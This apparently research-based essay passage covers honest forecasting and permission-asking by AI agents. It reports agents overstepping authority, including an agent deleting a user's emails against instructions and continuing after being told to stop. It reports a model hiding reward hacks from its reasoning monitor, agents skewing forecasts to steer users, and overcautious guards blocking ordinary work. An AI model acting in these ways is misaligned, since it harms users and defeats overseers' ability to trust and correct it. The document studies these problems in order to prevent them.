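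Hudson tested this in an artificial setting with eight possible actions, using a training method that deliberately accounted for how forecasts affected the choice. The model's forecasts became more accurate for the actions the simulated user chose. Across all eight actions, accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The experiment shows that the incentive can have this effect, but it does not show how often ordinary training would create the incentive.

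### Sometimes taking the worse option

The agent would have a reason to be honest about both methods if the user sometimes chose the one that looked worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that honesty is the single best policy for every forecast only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The developer also has to divide the score for an action by the probability of choosing it.

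Suppose the user picks the better-looking method 99 times in 100 and the other one once. The rare choice then counts 100 times as much, to make up for its rarity. An honest agent's average score is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, whichever method the user prefers. If the agent lies by giving compressing a 20% chance, the average score for that forecast rises to 0.34 and the total to 0.5275, so the lie now worsens its score.

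Testing the forecasts for compressing and moving would mean occasionally finishing late. To test the forecast for deleting the only copy of the login records, the user would have to let the agent really delete them once in a while, against its own advice. Hudson points out that people often can't commit themselves to an action that bad. Making it extremely rare doesn't help much, because each test still destroys something and a rarer action takes longer to provide any evidence. If the user makes three such decisions a day and picks the destructive option once in 10,000, the first test will take about nine years on average.

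The developer could do some of this testing without the damage by running the rejected command on a copy of the server and checking which programs stopped working. This would not test the forecast about the auditors, because they will not visit the copy.

### Paying for good results

A developer can avoid random choices by asking the agent what to do and rewarding it for how well things turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares this to giving an adviser shares in the user's project. The shares give the adviser a reason to recommend the best plan. The user can learn how good the adviser thinks the plan is by selling the shares at rising prices. If the first costs $1, the second $2 and so on, an adviser who expects each share to pay $6.50 will buy six.

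Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the user can get little more than this. A reward that produces good recommendations can't also give the adviser an incentive to reveal the probability of a particular outcome. Any extra reward for accuracy favours plans with predictable results. In their example, the best plan has several equally likely outcomes, and another plan is certain to turn out badly. An adviser rewarded for accuracy recommends the bad plan because its outcome is easier to predict.

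This is a serious limit for pre-action assessment. The user wants to hear about the audit, and a figure for the plan's overall value doesn't include that information. The developer would also have to put a value on every outcome, which reporting to the user was supposed to avoid. And an adviser with shares has a stake in what happens, while Karnofsky wanted a tool without one.

Agents often have a stake in the decision, because training rewards them for finishing tasks. An agent trying to free up disk space, for example, has a reason to play down the risk of deleting the logs. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating an expert for whatever it loses when the decision goes against its interests, so that it gains nothing by misleading the decision maker. But in Boutilier's model, the decision doesn't affect the event the expert is forecasting,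 so the method doesn't directly apply to forecasts of an action's consequences.

### Using two forecasters

Hudson's solution is to have two agents forecast the same actions and to score each by how much its forecast beats the other's. If both are honest, they tie no matter which action the user takes, so neither gains by steering the choice.

The user in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. Suppose one agent forecasts the true 50% chance for compressing the logs and the other says 20%. The user still compresses them, and the agent that said 20% loses by an average of 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, since lower scores are better. An agent that exaggerates the chance for moving the logs to 80% gets the user to move them, but it also loses, scoring 0.49 on average against the honest agent's 0.1875. If both agents told the same lie about compressing, either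 could win by switching to the true forecast.

In the artificial setting with eight actions, this scoring kept models from learning to steer the user and reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that both agents know the true probabilities, and it guarantees full honesty only for the action the user takes, so forecasts for rejected actions may still be somewhat wrong.

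Two honest forecasts can still leave out the outcome that matters. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give an example in which a company decides whether to replace its software:

| Outcome and its value to the company | Keep the old software | Install the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the target (10) | 5% | 45% |
| Meets the target (9) | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure (5) | 25% | 5% |
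| Major failure (0) | 5% | 20% |
| Average value if the report lists all four | 7.6 | 7.45 |
| Average value if the report combines the failures | 7.1 | 7.825 |

For the last row, we assume that a company told only about "failure" treats the two kinds as equally likely. Every number in the shorter report is correct, but the company installs the new software, even though it would have kept the old software if it had seen the full list.

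Hudson and colleagues proved that no reward can reliably get a single agent to give the shortest report that includes everything relevant. Sometimes a report with no details is enough, because no detail would change the decision. For the agent to give that report in those cases, the developer has to give it the highest score. But then the agent will give a report with no details every time, and the user can't tell when it has left out something relevant.

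This can work with two agents. The first writes a short report, and the second may split any outcome in it into finer ones. If the split changes the user's decision, the second agent gains and the first loses more than it could have gained by being brief. On the server, the first agent might report a small chance of "inconvenience", which the second could split into slower searches and a failed audit. Knowing this, the first agent does best to include the audit in its report. A true detail can also mislead on its own, so another version lets the first agent reply with a further detail that changes the decision back.

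The method gives an agent a reason to look for what another agent left out. No penalty for visible mistakes can do this. But the method relies on the second agent knowing about the audit, and if both agents run on the same model and read the same files, they may miss the same things.

### Forecasts that change what happens

One of Merton's self-defeating predictions could easily happen on the server. Suppose the agent announces the chance that the server will overload this evening, and staff respond by postponing some of their work. Without a forecast, the chance would be 80%, and each percentage point the agent announces lowers it by 0.6 points. Announcing 80% lowers the real chance to 32%. If the agent announces 32% instead, staff postpone less work, and the real chance is about 61%.

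In the 1920s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem ruled out accurate economic forecasting. The economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that it doesn't have to. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, there is always a forecast that matches the result it causes. In the server example, that forecast is 50%, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

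Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes one way to find a matching forecast, which is to keep retraining the model on what happened after its last forecast. Here the announcements would go 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and eventually settle at 50%. If people reacted much more strongly to each change, the announcements could keep swinging without settling.

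When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. If an agent tells a company's customers that the company has a 95% chance of going bankrupt, they may take their business elsewhere and make the risk 95%. If the agent had said 5%, they might have stayed, and the risk would have been 5%. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so an agent judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that makes survival likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that an algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that are well calibrated after people react to them, but warns that these forecasts are not always desirable.

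Scoring forecasts on accuracy also rewards whatever makes the world easier to predict. The forecast that killed the patient in Viliam Bur's example would receive a perfect score.

When the agent reports privately to one user, it can avoid most of this by forecasting each action separately. "If you delete the logs, the auditors won't be able to get them" can be true even if it persuades the user to keep them. But these are the same forecasts that let an agent steer the choice, so the scoring problem returns. The agent also has to describe each action in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying a dish. If the agent predicts a disappointing meal at one of them, the professor may order something cheap there and make the prediction come true.

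Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes two designs for an AI that only answers questions. In the first, the developers sometimes hide the answer from everyone and reward the AI only in those cases, so it gains nothing from changing what people do. This works for forecasting what happens without advice, but people must sometimes go without the answer. In the second, the AI picks its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. An agent limited to "reversible", "irreversible" and "unsure" would have little room to manipulate the user, but it couldn't mention the audit.

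### Does the AI report what it expects?

An AI can predict something correctly and then tell the user something else. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described the problem of getting the AI to reveal its real prediction, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault that a person monitors through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and fool the camera, so that the person would think the diamond was still there. The AI might know that it was gone, and the problem is how to train it to say so.

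Suppose a server's dashboard shows a green tick beside last night's backup, but the agent has read an obscure error message and predicts that the backup won't open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter that Christiano and colleagues distinguished. A *direct translator* would report that there is no usable backup. A *human simulator* would work out what a person looking at the dashboard would conclude, and report that the files are safely backed up.

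The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer whenever the people grading them understand the situation, so training on those cases can't favour the translator. When the graders are wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose people grade 1,000 reports and make ten mistakes. The simulator agrees with them all 1,000 times, but the translator agrees only 990 times. The AI can become a simulator without any hidden aim, because giving the answers people expect earned the most reward.

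To reward honesty directly, developers would need to know what the AI believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that this may be impossible, since an AI may not have beliefs that people can interpret.

### What Google's accidental penalty did

Training can also teach a model to stop disclosing the shortcuts it takes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut to a good grade instead of doing the task properly. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

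Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

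This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned private reasoning, not reports to users. But the comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar result in *CoT Monitoring*, where models under strong pressure to avoid suspicious reasoning hid their intentions and kept cheating.

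Penalising the final answer can have the same effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes early experiments in which researchers penalised models for admitting in their answers that they had cheated. The models then stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, though nobody had penalised the reasoning.

Something similar could happen with pre-action assessment if developers train an agent on users' ratings. Users may give lower ratings to an agent that keeps interrupting them with warnings. The agent could improve its ratings by finding safer actions or by mentioning fewer side effects, and the second is usually easier. A developer who wants honest reports should therefore penalise the agent for causing harm but not for warning about it.

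### Attempts to get an honest answer

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and other work in which researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. This suggests that models often have knowledge that their answers don't show. However, a pattern that seems to track truth may instead track what people believe, because the two agree in most of the examples anyone can check.

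In the method from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, developers tell a model during training how good its grader is. The model learns how its answers should differ for weak and strong graders, and developers then ask for the answer an ideal grader would want. No ideal grader is used in training, so the model has to extrapolate correctly from worse ones.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators have proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system must predict whether a statement is true, not just whether someone would say it. An AI that has only learned to imitate people will repeat their mistakes and dishonesty.

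*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this by wording facts differently from things people say. For example, it distinguishes "the backup succeeded" from "the administrator wrote that the backup succeeded." A user can then ask about the backup itself rather than what an administrator would write.

The system must also state its reasons, and training rewards reasons that improve its predictions and are consistent with each other. For example, it would be inconsistent to give a 10% chance that the backup is broken and a 30% chance that the auditors will be let down because the backup is broken. These rewards make it harder for the system to invent a plausible explanation after the fact, but consistent statements can still be wrong. The proposal is presented as only a partial answer, because it covers only knowledge that the AI can put into words.

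### A forecaster that assumes the worst

Even an honest forecaster may not know which of several theories about the world is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that acts on the most alarming of the plausible theories. The paper compares this to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows who. In a vote, a member who foresees a disaster may be outvoted, but if the committee uses its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the danger.

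The members aren't all equally credible, so the guard starts by giving each theory a probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data. Suppose the server's guard has reached these figures:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm from deleting the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the logs | 90% | 1% |
| The auditors need the logs | 8% | 70% |
| A billing program still reads the logs | 2% | 95% |

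The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 8.4%. If the company accepts risks of up to 10%, a guard that uses the average will allow the deletion.

The cautious guard first filters out implausible theories. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps the auditor theory, because 8% is more than 0.05 × 98% = 4.9%, and drops the billing program theory, because 2% is less than 0.05 × 100% = 5%. It then takes the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories, which is 70%, and blocks the deletion.

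Bengio and colleagues proved a guarantee for this rule. Let P be the probability the guard assigned to the true theory before seeing any data, and let δ be the chance of failure the company will accept. If α is less than δ × P, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the guard never underestimates the harm from any action, however long it runs. This holds even when the agent's own actions affect the data it sees.

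They also give a simpler rule, which uses the single theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. In the table, that theory is the one about the auditors, at 0.08 × 70% = 5.6%. The rule works once the guard has seen enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much is enough. The proof also requires every observation to be an independent sample from the same source, which rarely holds for an agent that keeps changing its surroundings.

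The first guarantee has demanding assumptions too:

- The true theory must be on the list from the start. If none of the guard's theories includes an audit, the guarantee doesn't cover the harm from one.
- Somebody has to define harm, or the guard has to work out what people mean by it.
- The guard has to calculate the probabilities correctly, but for realistic theories it could only approximate them. An agent might also learn to find actions whose danger the approximation underestimates.

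Data about harm can also be misleading. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data, so the guard can't learn which it is supposed to prevent. The difference matters a lot if an agent can tamper with the records. With a small enough α, the cautious guard will probably keep both theories until the first tampering, and it can block that tampering if it is harmful under either theory.

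### Why the guard can forbid too much

A strong guarantee requires a very small α, which lets very unlikely theories block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a simple game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about which actions gave high rewards. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory thousands of times less likely than the leading one could then block an action.

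In the game, the agent earned points over rounds of up to 25 steps, but any payout above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the round. Over 10,000 rounds, a guard with a small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned very little. With α close to 1, the guard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that used the average chance of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The proof is useful, but this test gives no practical reason to prefer the cautious guard to the one that uses the average.

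Limiting the risk of each action also lets the total risk grow with the number of actions. In the game, even a guard that used the true theory often let the agent blow itself up when the limit was 10%. If every action carried exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For an agent that runs 200 commands with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one accident is about 87%. To keep the total risk low, the company would need a much stricter limit, and the guard would block even more actions.

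Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the problems they haven't solved, and suggest that the guard could learn from a person who demonstrates safe actions. Without such help, the guard may never correct a false theory. If it blocks every deletion of logs because a billing program might need them, the agent will never find out that billing works without them. Doing nothing can also be harmful, because a full disk may stop the server, and the guard may then find no option it can allow.

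The cautious estimate could still be useful in a report if the agent explains it. "Deletion blocked: 70% risk" gives the user almost nothing to check. If the agent says the figure is based on a possible audit, the user can ask the finance department whether one is due.

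## When should the AI stop and ask, and does a person's approval help?

Reading a report takes time, and an agent may run hundreds of commands in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file write and every command to the operating system. This stopped people from starting a long task and leaving it to run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) describes the same problem with a household robot, which would save its owner little effort if it asked for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner.

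Many people respond to approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had allowed every action to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an action has probability p of doing serious harm, and C measures how bad that harm would be. Asking uses up time worth I. If the action is harmful, the person notices and stops it with probability q.

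- If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × C.
- If it asks first, the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × C + I, because the person will miss some harmful actions.

Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × C × q > I

In the server example, suppose an interruption takes a minute of an engineer's time, worth $2, and the engineer catches half of the harmful actions. The other figures are also invented, except for the 8.4%, which is the average risk across the guard's three theories about the logs.

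| Action | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a scratch folder | 0.1% | $500 | $0.25 | No |
| Move the logs to cheaper storage | 2% | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Delete the logs | 8.4% | $20,000 | $840 | Yes |

The agent doesn't need a precise forecast to make the right decision in the last row, because asking about the deletion would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were only 1 in 4,000.

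But the agent does need to know that it might be wrong. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so it would have estimated the chance of harm as near zero and gone ahead. A safer version of the rule makes the agent assume a minimum chance of harm for certain kinds of action, such as deletions, even when it believes a particular action is safe.

The rule also produces odd results when people are careless. If q is close to zero, asking is pointless, but that doesn't make it safe to act. Suppose the engineer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, a figure from an experiment described below. Asking before deleting the logs then lowers the expected loss only from $1,680 to about $1,454. If compressing the logs would be safe and take an extra $30 of work, the agent should compress them without asking.

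Finally, each question can make people less attentive to the next one. In the same experiment, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop of 12 percentage points. If one session in ten contains a command that would do $20,000 of damage, asking 50 needless questions first would cost 0.1 × 12% × $20,000 = $240 on average. That is nearly $5 per question, more than the $2 of time each one takes.

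### Scoring actions by potential harm

Spielberg and Azaria proposed giving every action a *criticality* score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (potentially very harmful) and having the AI ask only about actions that score above a threshold. They scored potential harm rather than actual harm because working out the actual harm would take far more intelligence. For example, "Send the secret military report to B.M." gets a high score whether B.M. is a colleague or a spy.

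Their design splits a command into its verb and objects, then looks for three kinds of danger:

- **A destructive verb applied to something valuable.** Smashing a laptop scores high, but smashing a banana doesn't.
- **A dangerous object.** Putting detergent in a salad scores high. So does putting it in the laundry, which is a false alarm they were willing to accept.
- **Something the owner has listed as precious.** "Put the baby on the balcony" contains no dangerous word, but the agent would still ask if the baby is on the list.

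The overall score can be the highest of the three scores or their weighted sum. Using the highest is more cautious, because low scores on the other two can't offset a score of 1.

To set the threshold, several people look at sample actions and vote on whether they would want the agent to ask first. The designer then picks the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission. If 200 sample actions need it, the agent will miss up to ten. This doesn't limit false alarms, so an agent with a poor model would still ask constantly.

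Spielberg and Azaria didn't build a model in that paper, and language models have since made the word-by-word analysis unnecessary. The closest system in wide use is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026. A classifier (here, a second language model that labels actions safe or unsafe) checks actions that could do real harm and blocks those it classes as too risky or outside what the user authorised. The agent then tries another approach, and the user gets involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

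Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in early results, the classifier's fast first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. However, the two together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

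In that design, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and makes it harder for a malicious web page to influence the classifier. But if the agent has just read a policy saying that auditors need the logs, the classifier won't see it. A later version gets more information about the environment, such as whether a project has unsaved changes.

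### Choosing which question to ask

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan describe an agent that sorts features of the world into *free* (it may change them), *locked* (it may not) and *unknown*. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, and it asks questions to find a better plan.

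In one example, a robot has to switch something off across a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot first works out the best route for every possible set of answers about what it may change. None of these routes would disturb one particular box, so the robot never asks about it.

If it can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose the server agent has three plans:

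- Clear old installation files, which the user has already allowed. This is worth 4.
- Move the logs, which the user may or may not allow. This is worth 8.
- Delete the logs, which the user may or may not allow. This is worth 10.

If the agent asks about deleting, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed moving. The agent gets 4 when it could have had 8, a regret of 4. If it asks about moving, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed deleting, a regret of 6. So the agent asks about deleting the logs.

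Asking the user for approval is safe only if the user gives the right answer. With this method, the AI shows the user the most destructive plan because it is the most efficient, and a user who has forgotten the audit may approve it. When the AI asks, it should also tell the user what it predicts the plan will do.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers cases where the agent starts without a plan it knows is acceptable. The agent tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose there are two ways to free space, and both require pausing a database. One also requires moving the logs, and the other requires moving some backups. The chance of permission is 50% for the pause and 60% for each move.

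Asking about pausing the database first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for asking about a move first. The user is more likely to allow a move, but a refusal to pause the database rules out both plans at once.

Both methods require the agent to know every feature that might matter and exactly what each plan would change. That is reasonable when the features are boxes and doors, but an agent on a server can't ask about the audit if its list of features omits "evidence for the auditors".

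*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets a user set a boundary such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". The agent can then act within that boundary without asking again. In a small study of 16 people, users gave limited permissions like this 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as without it.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) scheduled checks throughout a long job, extending the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's earlier calculations of when software should step in on a single decision. Frequent checks take time but reduce the work that people must redo after a mistake. With checks along the way, 48 participants finished about 14% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The scheduling model minimises time and is based on the assumption that people can redo the work, so it is poorly suited to deciding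 when to check deletions.

### Learning from complaints

An agent can also learn from feedback which side effects people dislike, and then ask less often. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a method in which the agent learns a penalty for each side effect from people's reactions. The agent still puts its task first, but the designer sets how much worse it may do the task to avoid side effects, an allowance called *slack*.

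Suppose the quickest way to free the disk takes 10 minutes. With 10% slack, the agent can take up to 11 minutes. If archiving the logs takes 12 minutes, the agent will delete them instead, however much people complain. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that this makes the method unsuitable where safety is critical.

The feedback can also be biased or arrive late. The auditors' complaint would come three months after the deletion, by which time the agent may have deleted many other logs. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty also changes only after the harm. Learning from complaints suits frequent, minor annoyances, such as an agent that keeps reformatting people's files.

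### How carefully do people check?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

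Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers had no files to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than a deletion that is dangerous only because of an audit. Still, even if people were three times as likely to catch the obviously dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would miss more than half of them.

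These permission prompts mostly don't describe consequences, and people often just want to get rid of them. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent boxes without much thought when the boxes looked like familiar boilerplate. OpenAI's Model Spec warns about the same habit.

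People seem to look harder at plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections will be about design rather than danger, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they planned work with their agents and set limits in advance, as well as watching and reviewing the agents' work.

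A person can approve a whole plan at once instead of answering dozens of small questions. But that approval can't cover actions the agent thinks of later, such as the PocketOS agent's decision to delete a volume.

### Does explaining the consequences help?

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the person has to know what went into the file to see the problem.

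Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Approved harmful requests | Approved harmless requests | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
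| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

According to one sentence in the last prompt, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor. The sentence didn't indicate whether this broke the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Stating the consequence instead of listing the same facts in a log lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment. The plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so stating the consequence may have had no effect of its own. It didn't help when the harm depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

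Using the fullest prompt instead of the shortest raises q in the rule for asking from 45% to about 76%. For the log deletion, that increase is worth roughly $520 and takes an extra 17 seconds of reading.

But people also refused more harmless requests, and this matters more when harm is rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. If refusal rates stayed the same, people shown the fullest prompt would refuse about three more harmful requests than people shown the shortest one, and about 58 more harmless ones. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because half the requests in this study were harmful, and people who rarely meet a harmful request tend to stop looking for one.

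The consequence statements in this experiment were also correct. Hossain and colleagues want to test next whether people notice a wrong one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry that they won't. The paper presents a clearer display of an agent's work, which sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

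In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A good forecast could mislead people in the same way. A user who reads that the agent has checked for running programs, open files and free space may feel reassured, although none of those checks would reveal the audit.

The report should therefore give the user something to check. For example, if it says "The auditors may need these, and I found no other copy", the user can confirm that with one phone call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and saving stronger warnings for actions that aren't.

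### Deciding in advance

People can also avoid constant questions by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

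One group decided on every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest, including all seven excessive ones, for the group to decide. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Excessive actions blocked | Questions during the day |
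|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 60% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the person | 54% | 10.0 |
| The person's own rules | 40% | 10.9 |

People with their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

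It isn't clear why this group approved so much. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. The result is also somewhat tentative, because Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, and the study didn't involve anyone's real money or messages.

Halving the number of questions didn't make people stricter either. The group that had a model screen the questions first blocked slightly less than the group that answered all of them. Eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone out, since Anthropic's sharpest drop came after 50. But fatigue can't be the only reason people approve things they didn't ask for. They may approve a lounge pass, for example, because it sounds nice and the agent is already offering to buy it.

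### The agent that didn't wait

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent deleted her emails. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the instruction, which she later posted on X.

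The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost Yue's instruction when it condensed its history to fit all the mail into its working memory. It began deleting messages and carried on after Yue told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer hosting it. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated it.

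If a separate program had blocked every deletion until she clicked a button, the agent couldn't have deleted anything without her approval, even after forgetting the instruction. A test on a small inbox couldn't reveal the problem because the agent didn't have to condense its history.

That separate program also has to make sure the agent carries out the action that was approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the exact action as the system recorded it, not as the agent describes it, and checking again if anything changes after approval. Refusals need enforcing too, since one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

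### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks an agent to fix a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but the agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes some sensitive code.

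The researchers ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three pieces of software for running agents. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Because the tasks were built around situations known to lead agents to overstep, the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

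More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with agents overstepping 19.3% of the time at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a filter that detects only attacks would miss much of the overstepping.

Agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject area. The difference doesn't prove that asking kept agents within their authority, since they may be more likely to ask in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway.

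The 14.0% is striking because the simulated user was designed to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed, and it never got tired. The agents must have asked about something else, asked too late or gone ahead anyway. A real user who catches only some bad proposals would presumably do worse.

How the user words the command also matters. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless jobs with and without an explicit statement of what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the statement and never with it. On the server, adding "don't delete anything without another copy" would take the user five seconds and would protect the logs even if nobody remembered the audit, provided the agent didn't forget the instruction as Yue's did.

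### People who are never asked

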